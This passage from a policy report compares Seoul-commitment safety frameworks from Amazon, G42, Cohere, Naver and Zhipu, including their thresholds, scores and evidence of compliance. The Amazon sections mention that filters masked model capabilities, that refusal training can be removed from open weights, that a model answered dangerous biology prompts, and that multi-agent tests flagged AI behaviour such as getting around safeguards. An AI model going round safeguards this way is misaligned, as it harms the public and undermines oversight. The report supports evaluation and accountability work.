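The evidence that version 2.0 replaced the earlier framework is stronger. In August 2026 Naver's page on AI safety presented only version 2.0 and offered no other version for download. It called the earlier framework "ASF Beta", a label that did not appear in the 2024 text and suggests a trial version. Lee also describes version 2.0 as an update of the 2024 framework. Naver most likely edited the old files in the spring to put its new safety centre in charge, before version 2.0 was ready, and then left them online.

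Naver has therefore very probably replaced the 2024 framework, including its "do not deploy" cell and quarterly reviews. It has publicly explained its move towards services, as the Seoul text requires, but not why it gave up its only prohibition on release or why it no longer lists the disempowerment of humanity among the risks it manages.

The change also affects the count of companies that kept the Seoul promise. METR's December 2025 list includes Naver because of the 2024 text, but a strict reader could now object to the new text much as METR objected to IBM's summary of its governance.

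## How closely the frameworks resemble those of the leading laboratories

One framework can resemble another in its elements (the topics it covers), in its risk categories and thresholds, or in its wording, and a close match in one doesn't imply a match in the others. Amazon's and G42's frameworks include nearly all of the leading laboratories' elements and set similar thresholds, but their wording appears to be mostly their own. Cohere's and Naver's frameworks have much less in common with those of the leading laboratories.

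### Elements

METR's December 2025 comparison is the best measure of shared elements. METR began its list in August 2024 by describing what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. In the March 2025 edition, METR (2025) checked whether nine newer policies contained the same components. As expected, the three laboratories have all nine elements, because the list was based on their policies. For other companies, the count shows how closely a framework resembles theirs, and a good idea that none of the three had would not raise the count.

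The table shows which elements METR found in the smaller signatories' frameworks, and whether the Seoul commitments include each one. Naver's column describes the 2024 version of its framework.

| Element | Amazon | G42 | Magic | Naver | NVIDIA | Cohere | In the Seoul text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly: thresholds of some kind |
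| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards at deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly: timing |
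| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy on updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: explain changes |
| **Total** | **8** | **9** | **7** | **5** | **5** | **4** | |

Of the nine elements, all twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, accountability and a policy on updates. G42 has all nine elements, Amazon eight, Magic seven, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. Meta and Microsoft also have all nine, but xAI has six, fewer than Amazon or Magic.

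METR records only whether an element is present, which hides large differences between frameworks. G42, which has a governance board and yearly outside reviews, gets the same credit for accountability as Cohere, whose arrangements are much less extensive. Deciding whether an element is present also takes judgement. METR credited NVIDIA with three elements in March 2025 and five in December, although it had recorded no new version of NVIDIA's framework in between. A difference of one or two elements between companies therefore means little, but the gap between G42's nine and Cohere's four is too wide to be explained by differences in judgement.

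Naver's 2026 framework would lose at least its condition for halting deployment, because every cell in the new matrix leads to a launch.

### Risk categories and thresholds

METR finds that frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Amazon's framework covers all three, a selection much like OpenAI's, and G42's covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Seoul text names none of these dangers, so the companies must have found them elsewhere. Naver's 2024 text covered loss of control, which Google DeepMind addresses as misalignment. Cohere's list of risks overlaps with the laboratories' lists mainly on malware.

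The biological and cyber thresholds look like this side by side:

| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" | No threshold; under investigation |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" |
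| Amazon | "expert-level, interactive instruction" for a non-expert | Finding "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automating their exploitation |
| G42 | Help for someone with "only introductory biology experience" | Automating "powerful cyber offensive operations against unsecured or secured targets" |

Each biological threshold is based on how much the model would help an attacker with limited skills or resources. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of the attacker's background, while G42 assumes only introductory biology. G42's threshold is harder to reach in this respect, because a model that helps a science graduate might be useless to a beginner. G42's cyber threshold is easier to reach than the OpenAI one in the table because it includes attacks on unsecured targets.

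The smaller companies left out the upper levels that OpenAI and Anthropic include. OpenAI has a "High" and a "Critical" level in each category, and Anthropic has a second weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Amazon has one level per domain, and G42 has one per capability and promises to add more. Stelling and colleagues criticise Amazon for not explaining why it chose a single level or why it set that level where it did.

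Amazon also shares a more doubtful practice with the leading laboratories, that of considering how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Amazon with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as companies that do this. The practice can be sensible, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

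The similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The laboratories' thresholds in the table are from versions issued between April and September 2025, after Amazon and G42 had published. Among the passages METR quotes, the closest earlier match for both companies' biological thresholds is from Magic, another smaller signatory. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) dates Magic's policy to July 2024. Magic was concerned about a model giving "expert-level guidance" that would let a non-expert make a pandemic agent, or an expert make a new biological threat. Amazon's phrase is very similar, and G42's threshold has the same two-part structure. Earlier versions of the laboratories' policies might match even more closely.

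### Wording

No published study appears to measure how much text the companies' frameworks share. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks, not overlap between them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an Oxford comparison, which found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and in how specific they are.

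A few phrases resemble those of the leading laboratories. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Threshold" reads like a combination of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" and Anthropic's "Capability Threshold". At one point, Stelling and colleagues refer to Google DeepMind's levels by Amazon's term.

G42's framework is sometimes closer to Anthropic's. It promises to "solicit external expert advice for capability and safeguards assessments", while Anthropic promises to solicit outside input when "developing and conducting capability and safeguards assessments". Both companies also let staff report breaches of their frameworks anonymously. Few other companies promise anonymous reporting, so it is better evidence of a connection than a shared worry about biological weapons, which any company might have.

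These examples suggest that the authors knew the leading frameworks and adapted them. The examples don't rule out longer shared passages, but a simple computer comparison of the texts would find any.

### Whether resemblance goes with a higher score

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. Risk identification covers how a company finds the dangers it should plan for, and risk analysis and evaluation covers how it sets acceptable levels and thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks that they work, and governance covers who makes decisions and who oversees them. Each criterion gets a mark from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher first marked three of the areas and another marked governance, then two more reviewed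 everything.

The criteria reflect the standards of industries that have managed risk for decades, so low marks are unsurprising. The study also covers only what companies wrote, so a company could earn a good mark for having a threshold that is too high to be useful.

The table combines the scores, in per cent, with METR's count of elements.

| Company | Elements | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
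|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| G42 | 9 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 |
| Meta | 9 | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| Amazon | 8 | 18 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| xAI | 6 | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Magic | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
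| Naver (2024) | 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| Cohere | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Median | | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

Frameworks with more of the shared elements tend to score higher. The six with all nine elements average 25 per cent, and the other six average 13 per cent. Part of this difference is automatic, because several of the 65 criteria cover the same things that METR looks for, such as thresholds and conditions for stopping.

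But a framework can have every element on METR's list and still score poorly. The six complete frameworks score from 18 per cent (Microsoft) to 34 per cent (Anthropic). Magic's framework has two more elements than NVIDIA's but scores five points lower, partly because NVIDIA earns good marks for things outside the list, such as regular safety drills.

The smaller companies also earned some of their best marks on criteria where they matched or beat leading laboratories. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its security measures, while Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40. Naver got 90 for its board's oversight of risk, equal to OpenAI, and 90 for how often it planned to review its models, second only to Anthropic. On the criterion of having a management committee for risk, G42 got 90 for its governance board, and no other company got more than 25. Cohere, which came last overall, had the highest mark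 for ranking risks by severity and probability. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

An exact copy of Anthropic's framework would have scored 34 per cent, while one that combined the best version of each provision from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent. A company that copies only one leading laboratory also copies its weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the leading laboratories' fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

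G42's third place calls for some caution because, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, SaferAI helped write its framework. They gave G42 90 per cent for external audits because it promised to verify compliance every year, but in the passage METR quotes, G42 promises only a review of adequacy. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

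### Explanations other than copying

The Seoul text could account for much of the resemblance. It covers all or part of eight of METR's nine elements, so two companies could produce similar frameworks by following it without reading anyone else's. The exception is drawing out a model's full capabilities, which METR finds in only seven frameworks, including Amazon's and G42's. The Seoul text also makes capability thresholds optional, so including either element is a sign of outside influence. Amazon's and G42's frameworks also use thresholds, while Cohere's and Naver's include neither element.

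They could have taken both ideas from published guidance. The British government proposed seven practices for such policies in October 2023, METR published its first list in August 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum described its five components that November. The survey of emerging practices by Buhl and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, appeared only in March 2025, too late for the February frameworks.

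Naver published its first framework in June 2024, before METR's list or the Forum's components existed, which may help explain why it looked so different. Cohere published the framework least like the leaders' in February 2025, when all this guidance except the survey was already available. The difference was probably deliberate, since Cohere had argued against the usual emphasis on catastrophic risks.

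It is hard to tell whether a company followed METR's guidance or copied the three laboratories, though, because METR's list summarized those laboratories' policies. A company that followed the list would be copying the laboratories indirectly, perhaps without reading their frameworks.

The companies also shared advisers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Anthropic developed the first framework with METR in 2023. METR later advised Amazon and G42. In its press release, G42 credits METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its governance and its approach to reducing risk. G42 also scores best on governance, where it is second only to Anthropic. Shared advice therefore explains G42's resemblance to Anthropic at least as well as copying does. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, which thanks METR only for feedback.

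### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out the commitments of an imaginary developer, with gaps in square brackets for a real one to fill in. METR offers it as an editable file and has released it into the public domain, so anyone may reuse the text.

A company could use METR's example as a template, but METR does not present it as a model of good practice. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, tells developers to feel free to choose other commitments, and warns that the sample safeguards may be insufficient. In the November 2025 revision, METR added material from California's law on frontier AI and stated that the example did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements".

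METR's document cannot explain the resemblance among the Seoul frameworks, because the earliest version that METR links to dates from April 2025, by which time all six smaller signatories in the table of elements had published. Any influence may have run the other way. The August 2025 version describes a model that gives non-experts "expert-level, interactive guidance" on chemical or biological weapons, which is almost the phrase Amazon had used in February.

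A company that adopted the example now would in some ways have clearer rules than Amazon or G42, and copying such specific passages would be better than inventing a vaguer threshold. The example's cyber threshold applies once a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, the company would have to verify that thousands of hours of testing had failed to find a general way around its safeguards.

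### When the original changes

The leading laboratories keep revising their frameworks, so a smaller company's framework can retain a provision after the laboratory that inspired it has dropped it. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change. The Future of Life Institute has since urged Anthropic to reverse part of the revision.

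According to its website, G42 still had its own pause rule for inadequately secured models in May 2026. On paper, G42 had therefore kept a kind of restriction that Anthropic had given up, and the two frameworks had become less alike even though G42 had not changed its own. METR's nine elements and the 34 per cent score both describe the earlier version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework.

G42's framework doesn't show whether the company considered Anthropic's reasons and decided to keep its rule, or didn't revisit the question.

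Google DeepMind made a smaller change in September 2025. An earlier version of its framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. A company that had copied the old threshold would now have a more precise threshold than Google DeepMind.

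## What the companies did under their frameworks

A company can publish a good framework and then ignore it, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out a framework know far more than anyone else about whether the company follows it. Customers and governments can't easily tell, and neither can many of the company's directors and employees.

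Four kinds of public evidence help to close this gap:

- test results that the company compares with the thresholds in its own framework;
- a release decision that an outsider can trace back to the framework;
- named people or bodies that do the work;
- a check by outsiders who have seen more than the published framework.

A company that has published none of these may still follow its framework, since commitment VII of the Seoul text lets companies withhold some information. Concluding that a company broke its own rules would require further evidence, such as a reviewer's finding that it had skipped a required test.

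Amazon has published by far the most useful evidence. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., July 2025) reports how Amazon's most capable model at the time performed against the framework's three thresholds, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., January 2026) does the same for a newer model. Members of Amazon's responsible AI team wrote both papers and concluded that both models were below all three thresholds and safe to release.

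### Amazon's tests for weapons

Amazon began with public tests of knowledge and laboratory skill. The table gives the scores as percentages, with the older Nova Pro for comparison.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio: multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem: the same for chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA: choosing the right fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
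| BioLP-Bench: finding mistakes in laboratory procedures without multiple choice | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test: solving problems in virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |

The last row is the most worrying because both newer models beat expert virologists, who average 22.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues mention the experts' average but draw no conclusion from it. Neither report gives a score at which a model would have failed, so readers can see that the models improved but not how close they came to the threshold.

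For Nova Premier, Amazon also worked with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that assesses CBRN risks. Nemesys selected 120 prompts, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. It left out any question that appeared word for word in the WMDP tests. Three experts scored each answer blind. The model refused 17 per cent of the prompts, partly deflected 18 per cent, and answered the other 65 per cent directly. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

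The model answered 44 of the prompts that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues give this as a failure rate of 61 per cent, which implies about 72 such prompts. Nemesys concluded that the model regularly showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Amazon deserves credit for publishing this unflattering result, but the report describes no change to the model in response, only plans for more rigorous tests of later models.

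This was also a weak test of Amazon's threshold, which concerns whether a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Nemesys measured the quality of the model's answers, not what people could do with them, and it covered only biology. The model might have been well below the threshold, but 120 graded answers couldn't establish that.

Nemesys recruited nearly 800 participants for its much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite. It again judged the model to be below the overall CBRN threshold, but found that the model gave meaningful help with radiological weapons by improving the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of related topics.

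The best evidence that Amazon's framework affected a product is that Amazon changed a model's safeguards after an outside firm found a specific danger. The model was officially below the threshold, and the framework did not strictly require the change.

Amazon describes the study in only one paragraph. It doesn't say how much better the participants did with the model, what they had to do, or whether a comparison group used only a search engine. It also reports no second test of whether the new filters solved the radiological problem.

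The verdict is also a little confusing. Amazon's threshold applies to any one of the four kinds of weapon, so a model that helped a beginner build a working radiological device would cross it even if it was useless for the other three. Krishna and colleagues report that the model was below the threshold overall and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but they give no separate verdict for radiological weapons. Better attack plans may be a long way from a working device, but the report should have explained why the help it found wasn't enough to cross the threshold.

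### Cyberattacks and the effect of filters

Amazon tested both models on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program or website. Nova Premier showed more knowledge of computer security than Nova Pro but did not solve a larger share of the puzzles. Nova 2.0 Lite improved on Nova Pro by 7.5 per cent, which is three more puzzles if the figure means percentage points. Amazon found that the gains were mostly on easy puzzles.

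Amazon's own security staff then tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. For Nova 2.0 Lite, testers used Hack The Box, a platform where people practise breaking into realistic computer networks. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. They found only a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks and concluded that the model would not help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws.

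The results for Nova Premier are hard to interpret because its safeguards were on during at least some of the tests. In one challenge, the model worked out how to make a malicious file that would run commands on the victim's computer when opened. Amazon's content filters stopped it before it wrote the final code, so its failure to solve the challenge is better evidence about the filters than about the model's abilities.

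Krishna and colleagues often interpret unfinished solutions favourably. When the model outlined an attack on an encryption system but did not complete it, they suggested that the cause was probably its safety training rather than a lack of technical knowledge. If they are right, the unfinished solutions are evidence of good safeguards, but the scores are an unreliable measure of capability because they understate what the model could do for someone who got around that training.

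Amazon's framework separates capability evaluation from safeguards evaluation, but a capability test run with the filters on measures both at once. This matters less for a model available only through Amazon's servers, where the filters will also be on. Filters can fail, though, and Nova Premier answered 44 of the biology prompts that experts thought it should refuse.

The second report also contains a mistake that could matter if Amazon repeated it in practice. Krishna and colleagues at one point describe the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws, but Amazon's framework refers to a moderately skilled actor. A model that helped a competent hacker but not a beginner would cross the framework's threshold but not the report's. Krishna and colleagues use the correct description when stating their conclusion, so they probably applied the right standard.

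### Automated AI research and METR's review

Amazon's third threshold is so high that the company could easily show both models were below it. A model would have to replace human researchers completely, and neither could reliably finish tasks from RE-Bench, a set of difficult machine-learning engineering exercises. One exercise was to repair a language model whose stored representations of words had been damaged. Nova Premier submitted a version that crashed. Nova 2.0 Lite tried to copy the missing part from a smaller model but did not account for the difference in size.

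METR reviewed the results for both models and concluded that neither crossed the threshold. It rescored Nova Premier's work on six tasks by hand and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution. METR was not fully independent, because it had given Amazon feedback on the framework, but the results were so far below the threshold that another reviewer would very probably have agreed.

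METR noticed that Amazon's filters were active during some of Nova Premier's tests, which could make the model seem less capable than it was, and recommended repeating part of the work with them off. For Nova 2.0 Lite, METR also asked about the danger that Amazon could use a model internally for months before releasing it, which the framework handles poorly. Amazon gave METR information that put an upper limit on this delay and helped rule out that the tests had badly underestimated the model.

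METR still depended mainly on results that Amazon chose to share, as it acknowledges in its statement on Nova 2.0 Lite. A reviewer with access to the model could have run its own tests.

Amazon also tested Nova Premier by having several copies of the model cooperate or compete on invented research projects. Over 100 rounds, a group of AI judges flagged possibly unsafe behaviour, such as getting around safeguards, in 56 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 33 per cent for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and found none that crossed a threshold, and METR found no early signs of sabotage or deception. The increase was still large enough to make the next model's figure of interest, but Krishna and colleagues list such tests among their methods for Nova 2.0 Lite without reporting any results from them.

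### Amazon's release decisions

Both reports base the release decision on the framework, concluding that Amazon could release the model because it was below each threshold. They don't identify who made the decision or confirm that the senior leaders named in the framework reviewed the results. Both reports also claim that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, but Nemesys assessed only weapons, METR assessed only automated research, and Amazon names no outside reviewer for cyberattacks.

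Amazon's timing is harder to judge. It promised to publish information about its safety tests when it launches a frontier model. By 2 December 2025 it was selling Nova Act, which automates tasks on websites using a customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite. The full evaluation came out at least a month later. Amazon may well have finished the tests before the launch, but the report gives no dates for them.

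Amazon did not report separate tests of the model customised for Nova Act. Krishna and colleagues describe the original model's results as indicative of the customised version, which is reasonable if the customisation was minor. But further training to use websites could also make a model better at probing them for weaknesses, so a short cyber test of the customised version would have been worthwhile.

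There is some evidence that Amazon tests models throughout development, as it promised in its framework. A document from Red Hat, a software company, describes frequent safety tests of the Nova 2 family, including early versions, with a commercial testing platform. It doesn't connect these to Amazon's three thresholds, so the tests may have covered more ordinary problems.

After release, Amazon relies on filters and automatic monitoring. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also says that Bedrock, the cloud service through which the company sells its Nova models, does not store or review customers' prompts. Customers have good reasons to want that privacy, but it probably makes it harder to catch someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking requests over several weeks.

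None of this evidence shows what Amazon would do if following its framework meant giving up a launch. Its models stayed below every threshold, so it never had to make that choice. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Peter DeSantis, the company's AI chief, admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier". A company with weaker models can follow a framework like Amazon's by doing little more than running the tests.

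### A harder case: Amazon's open-weight model

In July 2026, *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that the company was retiring most of its main Nova models, including Premier, and moving resources to a new frontier model. In January, Amazon had promised safety reports on other Nova models as they became generally available. Read literally, that promise does not cover a model with a different name, but the framework's broader promise to publish information about tests covers any frontier model Amazon develops.

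On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, describing it as a frontier open-weight model. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, anyone may download, alter and redistribute it, including for commercial use, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. In Amazon's tests, Ergo scored 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. It was well behind on a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses, scoring 65.4 per cent against 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Still, DeSantis's remark from June is a weaker defence for Ergo than for the Nova models.

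Amazon's framework matters more for Ergo than for any earlier model. Amazon relied on training Nova 2.0 Lite to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring use. Filters and monitoring on Amazon's servers can't protect a copy that someone runs on their own computers, and an acceptable use policy won't stop someone planning a crime. Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with the model, and a user who can retrain the model may be able to remove it.

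The public would therefore learn very little from a test of Ergo with its filters on. A capability test would be useful evidence if Amazon had trained away the model's refusals first and finished the test before 1 December. Ergo's release would be consistent with the framework if the model stayed below all three thresholds in that test. If it reached even one, it is hard to see what safeguards could have justified releasing the weights.

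### G42

G42 has published the names of the four members of its governance board, who are responsible for its framework. That meets one of the four tests, at least for oversight. The framework also describes how G42 will evaluate models, but it gives no results.

G42's plan for outside reviews is more promising. As of May 2025, Homewood and colleagues had identified only two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to having outsiders check whether they followed their frameworks. If G42 counted from the framework's publication, its first annual review was due by February 2026. But G42 never promised to publish the findings, so it could have held that review without the public learning the results.

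The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer sees. Homewood and colleagues divide the possible sources into four groups:

| Source | Examples | What it could reveal about G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts | Whether the board exists and has the powers G42 described |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Whether staff have instructions for testing a model |
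| Operational | Staff interviews | Whether staff follow those instructions |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether the safeguards are running |

Most public information about G42 comes from structural sources. In the simplest review that Homewood and colleagues propose, a large accounting firm would also look only at structural sources, and the company would announce only that the review had taken place. Such a review of G42 would add little to what its website already shows. In their more ambitious version, the reviewer also examines internal procedures and interviews staff, and the company publishes the overall result every year. They recognise that smaller companies may find anything beyond the simplest review too expensive.

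A lack of published threshold tests would not prove that G42 ignored its framework. G42 could have cleared every model it released through its shortcut of comparing public benchmark scores, without ever needing an uplift study. It could show this with little effort by publishing one page for each model that lists the benchmarks, the scores, and the comparison model.

### Cohere and Naver

Cohere's framework contains no capability thresholds, so it would be unfair to expect a report like Amazon's. Cohere's rule is that safety must not get significantly worse from one model to the next. To show that it had applied this rule, the company would have to publish the old and new models' scores on the same safety tests and explain how much decline it considers significant.

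The other evidence comes from Cohere's own framework, which names the chief scientist as the decision-maker and describes penetration tests by an independent firm. These tests are more specific than the review G42 promised, and they are a real outside check if they happen as described. But the firm looks for security flaws, so it could approve the software without checking whether the model gives dangerous advice.

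Naver's clearest promise in its 2024 framework was to review frontier AI every three months. If Naver counted its own models as frontier AI, eight reviews would have come due between 17 June 2024 and July 2026, when it replaced that framework. The 2026 framework doesn't mention the quarterly reviews, so it doesn't show how many Naver held. A list of review dates would have helped without disclosing commercial secrets.

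There is better evidence that Naver has people doing safety work at its AI Safety Center. The list of 110 service risks reported in September 2026 suggests that this work continued after Naver published the new framework, though listing risks is only preparation for testing. Naver has also promised regular reports on its safety work. Their value will depend on whether they include results, such as a service that failed an evaluation and what Naver did about it.

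### Zhipu AI

Zhipu has not published a framework, so nobody outside the company can check whether it follows one. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy of notifying a regulator. The policy is unverified, but it suggests that Zhipu has some internal practice. In 2026 the company admitted that it had not published a framework, which means it missed the Seoul commitment but does not show that it releases models untested.

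CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give the public an outside estimate of the model's skill at cyberattacks, even though Zhipu published no threshold for that skill. Outsiders can run such tests on any open-weight model, but they need Amazon's cooperation to see how its Nova models behave without their filters.

However, CAISI tested only the model, so its results can't show whether Zhipu looked for dangerous abilities before releasing it on 16 June 2026, what result would have stopped the release, or who would have made that decision. The results also came too late to influence the release.

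### The five companies compared

In the table, "unclear" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question. It doesn't mean that the company did nothing.

| Company | Results against its own thresholds | Traceable release decision | Named people or bodies | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, for two Nova models | Mostly; the reports name no decision-maker | Yes, the testing team | Yes, for weapons and AI research |
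| G42 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, a four-member board | Promised; outcome unclear |
| Cohere | No capability thresholds to test against | Rule published; its use is unclear | Yes, the chief scientist | Security tests, by its own account |
| Naver | No capability thresholds to test against | Unclear | Yes, the AI Safety Center and the board's risk committee | Outside advice promised in 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | No published thresholds | Unclear | Unclear | CAISI tested a model after release |

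Amazon's framework shaped what the company published. Both evaluations follow the framework's three thresholds in order, use the methods it lists, and give a conclusion for each threshold. Without the framework, Amazon might have published the same benchmark scores, but readers would have had no promise to compare them with.

A framework with thresholds doesn't guarantee public evidence of how a company follows it. G42's framework did slightly better than Amazon's in both METR's comparison and SaferAI's scoring, but Amazon has given the public much more to check.

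### The study of the White House commitments

The largest comparison of promises with conduct covers an earlier agreement, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

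The average score was 53 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did much better than the others.

| Group | Signatories of the Seoul commitments, with scores | Other companies | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Forum members | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7 | None | 74.4 |
| Ten non-members | IBM 53.3, NVIDIA 50.0, Cohere 43.4, Inflection AI 36.7 | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 40.7 |

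Amazon is the only smaller Seoul signatory in the first group. The four smaller signatories in the second group average about 46 per cent, slightly above the average for that whole group. G42, Naver and Zhipu did not sign the White House commitments, so the study doesn't cover them.

Forum membership could have helped, because the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments and members can learn from each other's safety teams. Membership also raises scores directly. One of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded that point largely for Forum membership. But that point is worth only about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is almost 34.

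The members also differ from the other companies in ways that probably matter more. Four of them founded the Forum because they were already building the most advanced models, and companies that do so have more to test and more staff to test it. Some of the White House commitments hardly fit the non-members. Wang and colleagues note that it makes little sense to demand strong protection for model weights from a company that mostly doesn't develop models. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, seven months before the study's cut-off, and have the lowest scores of the six.

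Early signing is another possible explanation. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed that September average 44.6. But those seven are the six Forum members plus Inflection, so the study can barely separate the effect of signing early from the effect of membership. Inflection's low score is only weak evidence for membership as the explanation, because the company had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, which is enough to explain a low score on its own.

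Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on any question for which their search found no adequate public evidence, so a zero doesn't prove that the company was doing nothing in private. Eleven companies, including Cohere, IBM, Inflection and NVIDIA, scored zero on all three questions about the security of model weights. Less than two months after the study's cut-off, Cohere published its framework, which describes strict limits on who can reach unreleased weights. Cohere probably had most of those limits in place in December 2024 but hadn't described them publicly.

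The study can't measure what the Seoul frameworks achieved, because it ended before Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA published theirs in 2025. It describes how open these companies were beforehand. Amazon was already 23 percentage points ahead of Cohere, so some of the difference between Amazon's detailed test reports and Cohere's thinner record may predate their frameworks. IBM, which never published a framework for severe risks that METR would accept, was ahead of both Cohere and NVIDIA.

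## Whether adopting a framework leads to safer practice

A framework can make a company safer by giving its staff rules to follow and outsiders commitments to hold it to. It can also earn the company a reputation for safety that its practices don't justify. The most useful statistical evidence comes from the American chemical industry, where members of a voluntary programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies did. Like the Seoul commitments, that programme had no real penalties and required no outside checks.

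### How a framework could change what a company does

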